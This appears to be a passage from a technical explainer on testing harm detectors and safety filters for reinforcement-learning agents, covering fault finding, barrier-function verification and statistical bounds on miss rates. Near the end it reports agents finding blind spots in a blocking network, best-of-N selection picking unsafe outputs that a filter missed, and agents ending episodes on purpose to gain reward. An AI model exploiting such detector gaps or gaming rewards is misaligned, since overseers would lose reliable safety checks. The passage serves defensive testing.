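iPI decided almost all the test cases within a second, including some from problems with 80 whole-number variables. On most problems it was about as fast as TarjanSafe. On safe states in a version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird must dodge obstacles indefinitely, its advantage grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

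The same algorithms can find the step at which a run went wrong. Jain and colleagues work back from the harm to find an action that led from a safe state to an unsafe one, which they call a "fault". TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of failed runs, and in nearly all of those it found exactly one. If outcomes are predictable, an exact detector would flag the state immediately after the fault.

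If outcomes are random, these algorithms apply the strict definition of safety, so the car with slipping brakes would be unsafe whenever it moved. To find states from which harm is certain, the tester can treat each possible outcome of an action as a separate action that the agent may choose. Harm is certain from a state if the agent can't avoid it even when choosing the outcomes.

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues use these tools to search for failures, locate the faults, change the policy's decisions there and search again. Finding no new faults does not prove that the policy is safe, because search time is limited. In one benchmark, a formal verifier found failures that fuzzing had missed. A designer could improve a detector in a similar way by adding each miss to its training data, then testing it on fresh states.

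### Checking a value function as a barrier

Exact search is impractical for many continuous systems. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check a learned value function instead. The agent earns 1 for each safe step and 0 for a harmful step, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a perfect value function equals 100 inside the viability kernel. If harm follows within 10 steps of becoming unavoidable, the value outside the kernel is at most 9.6.

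Subtracting a threshold between these numbers gives a control barrier function. With a suitable threshold, the function still works if the learned values are wrong by up to about 45. If harm could take 500 steps to occur, the permitted error would shrink to about 0.3.

A program can test two conditions on sampled states. The barrier value must be below the threshold in every harm state, and every state with a value above the threshold must have an action that keeps the value from falling too fast. Tan and colleagues call the share of states that meet both conditions "validity" and the share above the threshold "coverage". Both measures are needed because a detector that flagged every state would have perfect validity but no coverage.

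They compared several network designs on a task in which a cart balances a pole. An ordinary network earned a return of 493 out of 500 with 48% validity, and one with bounded outputs earned 500 with 75% validity. The two networks therefore differed greatly in how well they represented safety, despite their similar returns. Even the best design did not prevent every failure when it filtered random actions, because its validity was only an estimate from samples.

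In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) avoid gaps between samples by dividing the whole state space into small regions. In each region, a program calculates bounds on the network's output and slope. It then proves that the conditions hold, finds a counterexample, or splits the region and tries again.

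The program verified all six test networks, taking between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes for each. An older solver took more than ten minutes on the network that the program verified in 1.7 seconds, and timed out on two others. The proof requires known equations of motion and rules out misses only for a system that obeys them.

### What 3,000 tests without a miss show

When proof is impractical, the designer has to rely on sampling. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 independent tests is

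(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the detector's true miss rate were about 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 independent tests would be 5%. With no misses in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 0.1%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

All 3,000 test cases must be states with no safe action. If the tester samples 3,000 states at random and only 1% have no safe action, the test contains about 30 relevant cases, and the bound is nearly 10%.

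The detector must also stay fixed. If the tester uses the same states to choose its threshold, the test needs more of them. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the formula

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

where ε is the permitted error rate, 1 − β is the confidence and d is the number of quantities fitted to the samples. For an error rate of 0.1%, 95% confidence and one fitted threshold, N is about 8,000. Smith and colleagues use a fresh batch of samples for the final check of each safe region they adjust.

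These bounds hold only if later states come from the same distribution as the test states. Where this condition held, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) permitted an error rate of 0.1% and found 3 errors per million new samples. But if the test states come from a cautious driver and a later agent drives faster, it may often reach states that the test hardly covered.

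The agent can also change how others behave. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not cross if the car accelerated. They collect new data after each policy update and add a safety margin that grows with the size of the next policy change. Their method requires known limits on how strongly pedestrians react.

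### Why training finds the misses

An agent in training searches for high rewards, so it can find misses that a random test would rarely reach. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a similar effect in language models. A model writes N answers, a safety filter rejects some, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. If a share ε of all answers are unsafe ones that the filter accepts, and these always score highest, the chance of returning one is

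1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With an error rate of ε = 0.1% and N = 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one error is 95%. A filter can therefore pass 3,000 random tests and still fail almost every time a program picks the highest-scoring of 3,000 attempts, if unsafe answers score higher than safe ones. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the filter's average error is, given enough attempts.

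An agent's attempts during reinforcement learning are not independent, so the formula does not predict how quickly it will find a miss. The Road Runner agent's discovery of a blind spot in its blocking network shows that agents can find misses. The best policy may also spend much of its time near the boundary of what is allowed, where small errors matter most. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves that if breaking a cost limit would earn more reward, the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows.

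When training uses early ending, an agent can benefit from a danger the detector misses if the resulting harm goes unpenalised. This can happen when the episode reaches its time limit before the harm occurs, or when a learned simulator fails to predict the harm. To look for such misses, the tester can train a separate agent that earns reward only for causing harm that the detector did not flag beforehand.

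### Symptoms and checks

Problems often show up in training records before a full test:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes keep getting shorter | The detector trains on its own flags as if they were harm, or the terminal value is so high that the agent ends episodes on purpose | Let a random 5% of flagged episodes continue and count the survivors; lower the terminal value |
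| The agent stays still | The penalty is too large, or false alarms block the route to the goal | Measure task completion; audit the flags along a known safe route |
| Harm occurs without warning | The look-ahead is too short, or the training data lacked this kind of harm | Find the last avoidable state and examine the detector's estimates from there on |
| Harm returns when the detector is removed | The detector's interventions kept the agent safe, so the agent did not learn to avoid the danger | Count interventions per episode; retrain with a penalty for each and test again with the detector off |
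| Harm increases after further training | The agent has reached states outside the test, or found misses | Collect new test states from the latest agent |

Task completion matters because low cost alone does not show that an agent succeeded. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which some methods often reduced their costs by staying in safe regions without finishing the task.

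### What studies usually omit

Published experiments usually report the return and the number of violations. They seldom give the warning time, the number of harms with the detector switched off, or separate rates for misses and false alarms. Some also leave out harms that occurred while the detector or its backup policy was learning. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier safety tests outside planning research treated all unsafe behaviour as a bug, whether or not the policy could have avoided it.

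Studies of learned barrier functions often omit verification. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that a network trained to meet the barrier conditions at sampled states may not meet them elsewhere, and describes several earlier methods that did not check this. SafeFall's results are more informative than most because they include both false flags and warning times.
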